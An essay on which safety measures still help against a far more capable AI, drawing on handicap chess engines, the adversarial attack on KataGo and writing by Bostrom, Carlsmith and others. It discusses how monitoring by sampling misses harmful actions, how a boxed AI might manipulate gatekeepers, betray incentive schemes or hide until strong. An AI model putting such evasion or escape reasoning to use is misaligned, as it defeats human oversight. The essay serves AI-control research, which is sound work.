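# Which safety preparations remain useful against a far more capable adversary

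## The argument that preparation is pointless

A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Researchers who expect companies to build one have proposed many ways of staying safe if its goals differ from human ones, such as sealing it inside an isolated computer system, watching it for signs of trouble, writing software without exploitable flaws, and slowing its development. According to the futility argument, no preparation changes the outcome against a far more capable adversary, because the adversary will outthink whatever people set up. If the argument is sound, much work on AI safety is wasted.

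People usually make the case through chess. Robert Miles, who makes widely watched YouTube videos about AI safety, compared humanity against a superintelligence to an amateur against a grandmaster. He thought the details of such a fight beside the point, because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". The quotation comes from a critic, the pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*

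Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a sharper version of this argument on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their page *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* uses the chess program Stockfish as an example. You would have to play at least as well as Stockfish to predict its moves, but you need to know hardly any chess to predict who will win. They expect the same of AIs that act in the real world. As an AI gets smarter, it becomes harder to predict what it will do but easier to predict that it will achieve its goals.

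The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this argument to containment, which means restricting an AI system so that it can affect the outside world only through approved channels. In his 2015 talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, he pointed out that human hackers often find bugs in secure software and can get past disconnected networks by manipulating employees. He did not trust either barrier to hold something much cleverer than a hacker, and said that "sooner or later, it will out." He was not reassured by an off switch either. He argued that chimpanzees had good reason to stop humanity but never did, because humans anticipate threats and plan around them.

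The futility argument starts from these people's premises, but none of them concludes that preparation is useless. Bostrom said that the more of the problem humans solve in advance, the better their odds. He wanted the effort to go into the AI's values, so that it would be safe even after getting out. In a 2025 interview, *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator*, Miles told Shapira that he dislikes the word "doom" because it suggests an inescapable peril, and he thinks this one is "very escapable". *We'd Lose*, a resource page for the chapter of that name in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes countering or containing a superintelligence as "a dicey affair", and their remedy is that nobody should build one.

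### The premises

Written out, it goes roughly like this:

1. A far more capable adversary chooses among routes to its goal that its opponents cannot list.
2. A defence blocks only the routes that its builders foresaw.
3. One open route is enough for the adversary.
4. So defences do not change the outcome.

The argument includes a modest and very plausible claim, that humans cannot foresee how they would lose. Its conclusion, that nothing humans do alters the odds, is much stronger. Readers can easily accept the modest claim and come away believing the strong one.

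An amateur cannot predict Stockfish's moves, even when it starts the game without its queen. But titotal, a fairly ordinary player, beat it most of the time with that handicap (engines trained for the handicap do much better). Stockfish's victory in a normal game is predictable because both sides start with equal forces and people have long experience of how stronger players fare against weaker ones from that position, not because its moves are unpredictable.

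The strong claim follows from the modest one only with the premise about foreseen routes, and that premise is false as a general statement about defences. Suppose a company gives an AI system a payment card with a limit of 100 dollars. The limit stops every purchase above 100 dollars, including ones the company did not foresee. It is not a complete defence, because the system could still persuade somebody else to pay. But it removes an affordance, which is something the system's situation lets it do, such as send messages, run code or spend money. Removing an affordance blocks every plan that needs it, whether or not anyone had thought of the plan.

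To use invented numbers, if the adversary has 100 possible routes, each with an independent 5 percent chance of working, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4 percent. If the defenders foresee half the routes and block them completely, the adversary's chance of success is still 1 − 0.95^50, or 92 percent. I suspect most of the futility argument's appeal comes from reasoning like this.

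Now suppose the defenders find a measure that makes every route ten times less likely to work, even though they don't know what the routes are. The adversary's chance of success becomes 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39 percent. Real routes are not independent. Many of them need the same money, hardware or network access, which is why a single measure can affect so many.

The premise is true of a lot of defending. In Yudkowsky's parable *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025), a small-town chess player, Mr. Humman, loses to a visiting International Master. The Master tells him that he keeps arranging positions that look strong, with no feeling for how they will become vulnerable fifteen moves later. Humman does not notice that he is losing until almost the end, and he blames luck. Anyone who judges a defense by the attacks he can imagine is in the same position. But Humman is playing an even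 game, in which he has nothing to rely on except his own foresight.

### Strategies humans could not think of, or could not notice

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, calls the unlisted routes superhuman strategies. A strategy may be superhuman because humans could not have come up with it beforehand, because they cannot recognise it as harmful while the AI is carrying it out, or both. The two kinds call for different defences.

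A strategy that humans could not have thought of may get past the defenses they set up in advance, but people keeping watch may still notice it. Museum staff may have no idea how anyone could enter the vault and still know what to do if they find a stranger in it. A strategy that humans cannot detect will get past the people keeping watch, but humans can still block it in advance if they can think of it. A cook who knows about a tasteless poison will not notice it in the soup, but he can keep the kitchen locked. Only a strategy that humans can neither think of nor detect defeats both kinds of defense, at least when humans have no help with either.

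Carlsmith thinks this is the main reason people who work on AI alignment have traditionally doubted containment. He does not rule out containing even a full superintelligence, but he expects that closing off its options would take superhuman help, perhaps from weaker or more specialised AIs that people have better reason to trust. Containment is more promising for an AI nearer the human level, because the problem as he frames it disappears if humans can detect every harmful strategy the AI is able to pursue. He adds that such an AI would probably have uneven abilities, and might be undetectable in some areas but clumsy in others.

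Monitoring can also fail without the AI using a surprising strategy. Checking every action is impractical, so overseers may check only a sample. If they check a random one in ten and the harmful plan needs only three actions, they have about a 73 percent chance (0.9³) of missing all three. They may also check a harmful action too late because the AI carried out the whole plan within a few minutes.

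Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas, calls an agent "strongly" uncontainable if it knows facts that we lack and can use them to build strategies that we would not recognise in advance as successful. Besides failing to think of such a plan ourselves, we could be shown it and still not see that it works. The companion entry *Strong uncontainability* argues that, for most practical problems, nobody in the tenth century could have verified the best solutions available to modern science.

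Yet the same entry says that no agent can have this property in every domain, and the counterexample is tic-tac-toe. A careful child can draw against any opponent that can do nothing except put marks on the grid. *Rich domain* gives two conditions that a domain must meet before superior intelligence has this kind of advantage. The space of strategies must be too large and irregular for us to search for all the best ones, and the known mechanics of the domain must not let us easily place absolute bounds on what can happen. The futility argument omits the second condition. If we can prove that something is impossible under the rules, it does not matter how many strategies we failed to consider.

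The entry orders domains from tic-tac-toe as a purely logical game, through chess and Go, to *real-world* tic-tac-toe, and then to the human brain, the Internet and the world at large. Real-world tic-tac-toe ranks above logical Go because a physical opponent might bribe or distract you. A bound proved within the rules of a game therefore protects you only while the adversary is confined to those rules.

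People disagree about how much of the real world is rich in this sense. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* gives paperclip manufacture as an example of a problem humans understand fairly well: metal ore comes in, somebody rearranges its atoms, and paperclips go out. It argues that a superintelligence's advice on how to do this better would not look like unrecognisable magic. When Shapira suggested that humans have already picked the low-hanging fruit of intelligence, Miles said that argument "works very well in 1200", which is in effect a reply to the paper too. Both points seem right about different things, since people in 1200 had no idea of electronics but were right about how to draw at tic-tac-toe.

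### Positions that no intelligence can win

In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel grants, for the sake of argument, a machine a hundred times smarter than a human at every kind of problem humans face, and says he still would not worry. His title alludes to the Kobayashi Maru, a training exercise in *Star Trek* that cadets cannot win. A mediocre chess player would beat the machine if it had only a king and pawns. In the strategy game StarCraft, he thinks a thirty-second head start would probably let excellent human players win consistently, because even if the machine thinks faster, its side of the game does not run faster.

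Hoel then imagines a game called Conquer the World, in which a lone agent must subdue every nation on Earth without dying. He thinks no strategy wins it reliably, however clever the agent, because humanity has overwhelming resources and is too large and chaotic to plan against with limited data.

This objection targets an unstated step in the argument from the three premises. Even if humans cannot list the adversary's routes, it does not follow that any of them works. The chess example shows that hopeless positions exist. It is much less clear that a superintelligence would be in one, and Hoel's game puts it there largely by making it fight alone and in the open.

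Several readers objected to this. One commenter on Hoel's essay says that people can steer a chaotic system without predicting it, and that small nudges can have large effects. Another expects humans to hand over control voluntarily, one decision at a time, until they are the ones in the no-win scenario. In the LessWrong discussion of titotal's post, *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, a commenter observes that a clever party with few resources would avoid the battle. It would first make alliances, hide, and gather strength, as even a human in its place would think to do.

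Hoel's argument holds only under some conditions. Intelligence does not win from every position, so the position matters, and people can work on it beforehand. titotal reaches a similar view but acknowledges that we cannot learn from chess how large the real-world equivalent of a queen would have to be.

### Four ways of limiting what an AI can do

Bostrom sorted the available methods in *Superintelligence* (2014), and the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies published the philosopher John Danaher's summary of the relevant chapter. Boxing confines the AI physically or restricts the information that flows in and out, in the extreme case to a terminal that answers only yes or no. Incentive methods arrange the AI's surroundings so that cooperating is the best way to serve its goals. Stunting limits the AI by giving it slow hardware, little memory or a narrow range of data. Tripwires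 trigger a preset response, such as an automatic halt, when a sensor detects that the AI is trying to breach its confinement, has gained a worrying new ability or has changed internally in a suspicious way.

Bostrom had doubts about all four, but only some of those doubts concern foresight. Boxing may fail because of a channel that nobody thought of, or because the AI manipulates its human gatekeepers. The premise about foreseen routes fits the overlooked channel well. Stunting poses a dilemma about usefulness, because an AI held back too much is just another dumb program, while one held back too little overcomes the handicap. One of his worries about tripwires is that developers will lose patience with repeated halts and undermine the system themselves, which could happen even without a superintelligence.

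His most developed incentive scheme is odd but bears directly on the futility argument. The AI's final goal is to receive certain secret strings of numbers, which people create beforehand and destroy if it ever tries to seize them. The first string gives the AI 99 percent of the satisfaction it could possibly have, the second gives 99 percent of what remains, and so on. Suppose the AI believes that any betrayal carries at least a 2 percent risk of losing the next string, while cooperation carries less than a 1 percent risk. The next string alone then makes cooperation worth more than 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 of the maximum. If losing that string means losing all the later ones too, betrayal is worth at most 0.98, slightly less than cooperation, even if success would bring the AI everything else it could want.

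This result doesn't require anyone to list the possible betrayals, but it does require that the AI actually want what its designers meant it to want, and that it believe the 2 percent figure. A sufficiently capable AI might find a betrayal that it rates as safer than that, and the calculation would then favor betrayal. As Danaher's summary notes, it might also come to distrust the people who hand out the strings, or fear a change of regime, and take precautions of its own. So the scheme still depends on the capability gap (how much better one party is than another at reaching its goals against opposition), but in an identifiable place, the AI's estimate of its chances.

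### How much more capable

"Far more capable" covers a wide range. In chess, Elo ratings measure playing strength and can be used to compute the expected score between two players. titotal puts his own rating at about 1100, former world champion Magnus Carlsen's at 2853 and the program Stockfish 14's at roughly 3549. Carlsen is far more capable than titotal, but Stockfish is far more capable than Carlsen, so a defence that works against Carlsen may be useless against Stockfish.

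No comparable scale exists for acting in the world, but we can describe the ends of the range. Near the bottom is a system somewhat better than the best humans. Miles points out that imagining abilities well beyond any individual's takes no exotic assumptions. He gives the examples of all humanity working on a single project, or a project the size of the Apollo programme in which everyone had the mind of the mathematician John von Neumann. Bostrom uses physics to argue that there is room above that, since a neuron fires perhaps 200 times a second and a transistor switches billions of times. At the top is AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, which is impossible to build. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion notes that a person can draw even against AIXI at tic-tac-toe, as long as it can act only through legal moves in the game.

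The futility argument depends on assuming that what is certain about AIs at the top of this range is also certain about the rest. The first AIs to exceed humans will presumably not be at the top, and Carlsmith sees these weaker AIs as the most likely source of help in building defences against stronger ones. A defence that would eventually fail may hold for as long as people need it. How long that is remains uncertain, and Bostrom, for one, expected progress to pass quickly through the human level without stopping.

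The opposite error is to assume that a defence that holds against a slightly stronger adversary will hold against any adversary. Defences that rely on guessing what the adversary will try should get weaker as the gap in capability widens, because more of its options will be ones nobody guessed. Other defences rely on a proof, a missing resource or a physical limit, and for these one can ask how wide the gap would have to be before it made any difference. The question for each case, from handicap chess to halts at an AI laboratory, is therefore whether the defence depends on foreseeing the adversary's moves.

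## Chess engines that start without some of their pieces

Chess players have long used odds to make unequal games interesting. The stronger side starts without one or more of its pieces, and both sides then play by the normal rules. Odds make the usual example for the futility argument measurable, because people can vary the handicap until the weaker player starts to win.

The capability gap also has a number in chess. If D is the opponent's Elo rating minus the player's own, the player's expected score is

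E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal players each expect 0.5, and a player 400 points behind expects 1/11, or about 9 percent. For titotal against Stockfish 14, D is 3549 − 1100, or 2449. That makes 10^(D/400) about 1.3 million, so his expected score is roughly one in 1.3 million. The formula is crude at such distances. titotal thinks his real chance is lower still, about the same as his chance of stumbling on a bug in Stockfish's code.

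### An amateur with an extra queen

He then played Stockfish at its strongest setting on Lichess, a free chess website, with various pieces removed from its side. With Stockfish's queen gone, he won nine games out of ten and lost the other because he blundered his own queen. With both bishops gone, he won two games out of four, which he counts as about 50 percent, though four games are too few to estimate the rate reliably. With a rook gone, he lost about twenty games before he drew one and needed another thirty before he won one, a win rate of about 2 percent. He lost all of the few games he played with a knight gone.

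He left no piece unprotected, checked for forks (one piece attacking two at once) and pins, avoided adventurous moves, and traded pieces whenever he could. By the usual count a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so at queen odds he began with 39 points against the engine's 30, or 30 percent more. Once both sides have traded off all their knights and bishops, the count is 27 against 18, or 50 percent more. Trading also leaves the engine with fewer pieces to set traps with.

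The extra rook helped him much less than its point value suggests, since a rook is worth only one point less than two bishops. A rook starts in the corner and usually enters play late, so during the opening he was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms. By the time his extra rook could do anything, Stockfish had won back most of the advantage.

An extra piece is also worth more to a better player, because weak players are likely to soon lose the advantage. titotal estimates that the queen made him as strong as somebody rated about 3900, a gain of some 2800 points. Yet as a child he often lost to his father at the same odds. He quotes Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who now runs the odds engines discussed below. Kaufman estimates that a knight is worth around a thousand Elo points when the weaker player is about as strong as an International Master (the title below grandmaster), 600 when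 that player is rated 1800, and perhaps 50 for an average eight-year-old.

titotal presented his nine wins as a counterexample to Miles's claim. He also remarked, almost in passing, that a grandmaster might do better than Stockfish at rook odds, because a grandmaster could deliberately choose positions that an amateur would find difficult. That turned out to be the important sentence.

### Engines built for the handicap

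Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine that learned chess by playing against itself. Its developers put versions on Lichess that start without some of their pieces, and anyone can play them. In early 2024, Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* estimated the queen-odds version's rating at about 1800 in rapid games, which last around fifteen minutes a side. titotal's rapid rating was 1600. The formula gives him an expected score of 24 percent against this version, although he had won nine games in ten against Stockfish with the same extra queen.

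The engines then improved quickly. Later in 2024 the developers trained a network specifically for odds play. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports an unofficial match in which this network started without a knight against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, winning 14 of 18 games and drawing two. The best earlier result at similar speeds was by the engine Komodo Dragon, which won only 3 of 21 knight-odds games against grandmasters and lost 10.

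In May 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, who regularly wins online blitz tournaments, played the knight-odds version with three minutes for each game plus two seconds a move. He won the first game but later lost ten in a row. His score of 12.5 percent was still far better than that of other top-50 players, who had scored 4 percent in 80 games without a win (Kaufman, 2025, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*). Nakamura then lost a match at rook odds, where he had expected the larger handicap to help more than it did (Kaufman, 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*). At full queen odds, in three-minute games, the engine beat Jaan Ehlvest, once the world's fifth-ranked player, by three games to one. Ehlvest blamed his own haste, according to a message from Kaufman reproduced in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (Restrepo, 2025).

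All of these games were fast chess. The best test at slow speed took place on 29 November 2025 at the Jerusalem chess club, where 17 players rated from 1900 to 2463 played against an engine that started without a rook. Each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, and there was prize money for wins and draws. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports 18 wins for the engine, 8 draws and 5 losses. The engine scored 71 percent against opponents who averaged 2166, which corresponds to a rating of 2321 under the Elo formula. It played at blitz speed on a home computer, with up to a dozen games at once. The 2321 figure is imprecise because it comes from only 31 games, and 12 of the 17 players were between 12 and 23 years old, an age when official ratings tend to lag behind real strength.

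Lichess calculates an accuracy percentage for each player by comparing their moves with Stockfish's choices. Nobody in Jerusalem won at rook odds with less than 97 percent, and some players lost with 90 to 92 percent. The engine kept the positions so complicated that most players eventually overlooked something, often a tactic that a master would normally find given enough time. The five people who beat it simplified into winning endgames, much as titotal had.

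| Odds | Time per player | Opponent | Leela's wins, draws, losses | Leela's score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 15 min + 10 s | Lenderman | 14, 2, 2 | 83% | Marcogio9 |
| Knight | 3 min + 2 s | Nakamura | 13, 2, 1 | 88% | Kaufman |
| Rook | 3 min + 2 s | Nakamura | 7, 5, 2 | 68% | Kaufman |
| Rook | mostly 3 min + 2 s | top-50 grandmasters, average 2714 | 39, 11, 9 | 75% | Leela Chess Zero |
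| Rook | 90 min + 30 s | Jerusalem field, average 2166 | 18, 8, 5 | 71% | Leela Chess Zero |
| Queen | 3 min | Ehlvest | 3, 0, 1 | 75% | Restrepo |

In March 2026 Kaufman offered 300 dollars to the first titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games in which the engine started without its queen and the human without a knight. By his account in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), the engine scored over 86 percent in the first 300 games, against several International Masters and a grandmaster, so he allowed one extra second a move. International Masters and grandmasters then played more than 400 games at the slower speed. Only Jeffery Xiong, whose official blitz rating is above 2700, came out ahead. He won by 20 to 14 after losing on his first day, and it helped that he had already played many one-minute games against the queen-odds engine. Even the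 humans' wins took more than 70 moves on average. Kaufman opened a second challenge on 21 March, at odds of two knights, and expected that winning it would again take a player of about Xiong's strength.

The Jerusalem report also estimates the rating a person needs to score 50 percent in slow games. That is about 2400 (International Master level) at rook odds and about 2600 (strong grandmaster level) at knight odds. Its guess for two-knight odds is around 2000. In blitz at queen odds, breaking even now takes a player close to International Master level.

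### Why Stockfish did so much worse

Stockfish is a stronger chess player than anyone in these tables, but it did badly against titotal because, like other ordinary engines, it looks for the move that does best against the best reply. When it starts a queen down, every move loses against the best reply, so its search does little to favor a losing move that would confuse a human over one that loses simply.

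*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, a post on Lichess, explains the alternative with rock-paper-scissors. A player who chooses each option a third of the time cannot be exploited, but also gains nothing from an opponent who always throws rock. A player who throws paper to exploit that opponent can be beaten by scissors. Leela takes this kind of risk when it gives odds. It retreats a knight to a worse square to avoid a trade, and it steers toward unusual pawn structures that few humans have experience with. An opponent of its own strength would probably punish such moves.

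Kaufman objects that avoiding trades is more than a trick to play on humans. Against any opponent it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4, so a side with less material should keep pieces on the board if it plausibly can. By the same arithmetic, titotal benefited from trades because he had more material, and he won partly because Stockfish let him make them.

Leela's developers first shaped its style with a setting called contempt, which makes the engine expect replies weaker than the best ones. In *GM David Navara*, Sadler (2024) connects this setting with Leela's knight-odds match against Navara in March 2024. The developers then fine-tuned the network on knight-odds games between Leela and another engine that imitates strong human players, which gave Leela a lot of practice against human-like mistakes.

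Longer searches still made Leela weaker at queen odds. Before each move, Leela explores a tree of possible continuations, adding one position at a time. At every branch it follows the move with the best combination of average result so far and a bonus for moves that the network rates highly but the search has seldom tried. It does this for both sides, so the longer it searches, the better the replies it finds for its opponent. At queen odds Leela has to rely on traps, and a long search refutes every one. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) measured the effect against a fixed opponent. The ordinary method won 35 percent of games when it searched 800 positions per move, but only 25 percent when it searched 20,000.

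Joshi's remedy is to stop the imagined opponent from improving. After a set number of visits to a position where it is the opponent's turn, the program records how often it has tried each reply. From then on, it picks the opponent's replies at random in those fixed proportions, even if some turn out to be bad, while it keeps improving its own moves.

In an invented example, a trap gives the engine a 90 percent chance of winning if the human makes the natural reply and 10 percent if the human finds the refutation, while a quiet move always gives it 20 percent. A long ordinary search settles on the refutation and values the trap at 10 percent, so the engine plays the quiet move. If the frozen proportions are 60 percent natural reply and 40 percent refutation, the trap is worth 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 58 percent, and the engine plays it. With this method, Joshi's win rate rose to 58 percent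 at 800 positions and 82 percent at 20,000. The change added about 150 Elo points to the Leela odds engines' results against people online.

The network in the Jerusalem match was a year old, and the developers credit most of the recent progress at rook odds to search. To shrink people's safety margin, the engine needed a better model of its human opponents, not greater raw chess strength.

### Who plays these games

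The odds engines passed a million games on Lichess in December 2025, nearly 700,000 of them at queen odds. These games are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the players chose when to start, when to stop and which handicap to take. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, which graphs results for many handicaps, reports that its author won a little more often than the graphs predicted. One likely reason is that people who win consistently stop playing or move to a harder handicap, while people who keep losing find it interesting and carry on. Another is that the engine moves fast and people copy its pace. A reader added that players may resign early because the games are unrated and the engine always accepts a rematch. Individual users can also distort the totals, and one spike in the graphs came from a single user who had played more than a thousand games.

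The author guesses that these effects inflate the engine's inferred ratings by a couple of hundred points. That error is sizeable, but much too small to support the conclusion that an extra queen is enough for an amateur. The Jerusalem match avoids most of this error because the players had money at stake, and most of them used real boards and entered their moves only when ready.

### How much material is enough

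A player who starts with enough extra pieces can still beat a far more skilled opponent. One commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who had played perhaps fifteen normal games of chess, beat Leela on about his ninth attempt when it started without its bishops and knights. One of his earlier attempts ended in stalemate. He traded pieces, as titotal had, until the engine had so few possible moves that he could check each one for danger. Hoel describes a more extreme case, in which one side has only a king and pawns and no amount of training would help it.

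Extra material helps a human against both Stockfish and Leela, but a rough comparison suggests that each point is worth much less against Leela. Going from rook odds to queen odds, a difference of four points by the usual count, raised titotal's equivalent rating against Stockfish from about 2750 to about 3900, or nearly 290 Elo per point. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) put the value of a point against its own engine at roughly 70 Elo. titotal's figures rest on few games, but he is also a weaker player than most of Leela's serious challengers, so by Kaufman's rule material should have been worth less to him than to them.

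So his experiment was right about Stockfish but badly misleading about superhuman chess players in general. Before these engines existed, people thought it obvious that a master with an extra rook would beat any computer in a slow game, but they had never tested the claim against a machine built to exploit masters. Anyone who tests a safety measure against a very capable system that is not trying to defeat it can make the same mistake.

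An extra piece is also unlike the spending limit on a payment card, which holds whether or not anybody is paying attention. Extra material is best thought of as an allowance for mistakes, which a clever opponent will try to make the player use up. With an extra queen, more moves are good enough, so the player needs less foresight, but still needs some. One participant in the discussion of the queen-for-knight challenge argued that the engine cannot win, or even draw, unless the human blunders. That is probably right, but it did not help the International Masters much, because the engine is so good at producing positions in which people blunder.

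People can also study the engine. Xiong lost on his first day before he won the prize. A reader of the Lichess data with a blitz rating around 2470 played about 70 games at queen odds, lost the first few, slowly worked out what to do, and stopped once his score was above 50 percent. Some humans were able to exploit weaknesses in Leela's play because losing had no consequences for them and the engine did not change from one game to the next.

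### Thinking time

Against top-50 grandmasters in blitz, Leela had a performance rating of 2909 at rook odds. In Jerusalem, at the same odds, its performance rating was 2321. The developers attribute most of this gap of nearly 600 points to the humans' extra time in Jerusalem. The gap is slightly larger than the 500 points they usually allow for the difference in quality between blitz and slow chess. In the queen-for-knight challenge, the engine's performance rating fell by over a hundred points when the games allowed one extra second per move, although many of the players had also gained experience by then.

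Whittington (2026), a chess programmer since 1980, dismissed the blitz results in *Queen for Knight challenge* because at that speed it is too easy to make "dumb errors of blindness". Kaufman replied that one can take several hundred points off the engine's rating for long games. He added that long games for money invite cheating, because players who secretly consult another engine are harder to catch. Whittington's objection weakens the general claim that Leela can give a grandmaster rook odds, but it matters less for contests with an AI in which the humans may not get to choose the pace.

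The benefit of slow play depends on which side uses the time. Leela moved at blitz speed in Jerusalem, so people did nearly all the extra thinking. Joshi's results suggest that the engine would also have gained a good deal from searching longer, now that doing so no longer spoils its traps. Nobody has run a match in which both sides take ninety minutes.

### Draws

A defender often needs only to avoid losing, and the human players did that more than twice as often as they won. The Jerusalem players won 16 percent of their rook-odds games but avoided defeat in 42 percent. The top-50 grandmasters won 15 percent of their blitz games and avoided defeat in 34 percent. Nakamura won 2 of his 14 games and avoided defeat in 7. Drawing also took less precision than winning, and some of the Jerusalem players drew with accuracy no higher than 94 percent.

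Pablo Ignacio Restrepo, an amateur who calls himself a "simple street fighter", took this further. He had played more than 3,400 games against the queen-odds engine by May 2025. Two months later, in reply to Kaufman's report on Nakamura, he posted three draws at rook odds. In each game he locked the position with pawns and then moved one piece back and forth until the game ended. In two of them that piece was his king, which moved between two corner squares. One game lasted 125 moves. The engine moved its pieces around behind its own pawns and never broke through. The draws show that the method can work for a player far weaker than a grandmaster, but not how often it works, because Restrepo chose which games to post.

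Some of this comes from how the engine is set up. Leela's search assumes an opponent good enough to score 50 percent at the given odds, so when the opening goes badly for Leela, it rates a draw by repetition as a fair result and often allows one. Weaker players accept the draw, while the titled players in Jerusalem played on, which is partly why the engine performed better against them. An engine whose developers counted a draw as a loss would presumably take more risks to avoid one, winning some games that Leela draws and losing others.

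A draw also ends a chess game for good, whereas an adversary outside chess can usually try again. If the humans avoid defeat in 42 percent of games, their chance of doing so ten times in a row is 0.42^10, or about 1 in 6,000. A defender who needs only a draw is much better off than one who needs a win, but must be able to draw nearly every time.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

In chess, both players see the whole board, the rules stay fixed and nobody can invent a new piece. titotal acknowledges that the real world has secrets, new technology and betrayal, all of which favour the cleverer side, and he says that humans would need far more than 30 percent more people to match the advantage of an extra queen. But humans' advantage could be enormous, since a rogue AI caught early might face the world's armies while still depending on humans for electricity and the computers it runs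 on.

That argument depends heavily on the phrase "catch early." One of his readers replied that detecting deceit is itself a battle of brains. In chess, the weaker side receives its advantage before the first move and can check it at any time by counting the pieces, whereas humanity would first have to notice that a contest had begun. Until then, it might give its advantage away without realizing it, for instance by giving an AI more money and computers because the AI seemed useful.

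The difficulty with titotal's extra rook also applies to human advantages over an AI. After Jerusalem, the developers revised their estimate of an extra rook's value at the start of the game to about 4 pawns, against 3 for a knight, and argued that the traditional value of 5 applies only to endgames. Armies and power stations are likewise less useful than they appear if their owners cannot agree to use them, or cannot do so in time. People can prepare for this by deciding who has the authority to shut down a data centre and making sure that they physically can, without having to guess how the AI would attack.

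People may also be able to control how much practice an AI gets. Leela became dangerous at piece odds by playing many games against imitations of human opponents, with no penalty for losing. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* quotes a list of handicaps that researchers hope to impose on an untrusted AI inside a company. The list includes giving the AI little information about the countermeasures and no chance to retry a failed attack. Under those conditions, an AI would be more like Stockfish in titotal's games, very strong but poorly prepared for its particular opponent. It would still have learned a lot about people from its training data, so it would probably be less naive than Stockfish was.

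Leela's developers know how far the margin has shrunk because people keep playing the engine and losing does no harm. Nobody can play a long series of games against a superintelligence to find out how large an advantage humans need. People will have to estimate it from weaker systems, as titotal did, and allow for the possibility that the next system has studied humans much more closely.

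## Go and poker: hidden weaknesses and unbeatable strategies

In handicap chess, the weaker side needed extra material. In Go and one form of poker, people have found ways to do well against far more skilled opponents on equal terms. In Go they found a flaw in one particular opponent, while in poker they worked out a strategy in advance that no opponent can beat by more than a tiny amount.

### A poor player that beats KataGo

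Two Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and try to surround territory. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a free program that learned the game by playing against itself, was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022. Its strength depends on how many positions, or "visits", it examines before each move. With 512 visits, its Elo rating is probably around 4500, more than 600 points above the best human's.

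Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker started with a random network, much smaller than KataGo's, and played against a copy of KataGo that did not learn from the games. To plan ahead, the attacker used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A random beginner would have lost every game against a strong opponent and learned little, so the researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo. They moved it on to stronger versions once it was winning often enough, and later let KataGo search more before each move.

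The first attacker they trained won by getting KataGo, playing without any search, to pass at the end of the game. KataGo's network estimated that it was far ahead, but it was behind under the scoring rules in use. The researchers then forbade KataGo to pass early, which stopped this attack. But the new rule created another weakness, because passing is sometimes the best move, and another attacker learned to set up positions where it is.

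When the researchers repeated the training against the patched program, the attacker found a much more serious flaw. The attacker places a small group of stones as bait. KataGo surrounds the bait with a ring of its own stones, the attacker surrounds the ring from outside, and KataGo fails to defend the ring in time. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the ring is captured.

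The attacker trained on about a million games, compared with some 57 million for KataGo, and used 14 percent as much training compute. It won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. When KataGo used 10 million visits per move, which takes more than an hour on good home hardware, the attacker still won 72 percent of 50 games. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits to find the right move in each of five positions where it had made its decisive mistake. It chose a losing move in all five.

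Yet the attacker is bad at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The attacker also played more than 2,300 games on a public server and ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. So the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats every professional, and a beginner beats the attacker. Elo ratings cannot represent a loop like this, and based on their ratings, the attacker should have had practically no chance against KataGo.

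Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the attacker's games and learned to use the method without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a bot based on KataGo, the strongest then available on that server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. TechSpot's *Human Go player thoroughly beats AI* quotes him as saying that the method is "not completely trivial, but it's not super-difficult" to learn.

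Without such a trick, the best human player needs a handicap to beat KataGo. 강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, reported that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost badly to KataGo in July 2026 and then won the next two games. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin had a head start of two stones, worth about 17 points, and five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. In the second game he settled large areas of the board early to leave KataGo less room to catch up, much as titotal traded pieces in chess.

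Strong programs have hidden weaknesses in games other than Go. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a two-player fighting game in which a program trained to exploit its opponents eventually beat the agents produced by every training method tested. People could also beat these agents fairly consistently by defending and kicking low at the right moment. In a card game, *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found that agents closely matched in direct play were 28 points apart against a program trained to exploit them, although this result comes from only one training run per agent.

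### Attempts to repair the weakness

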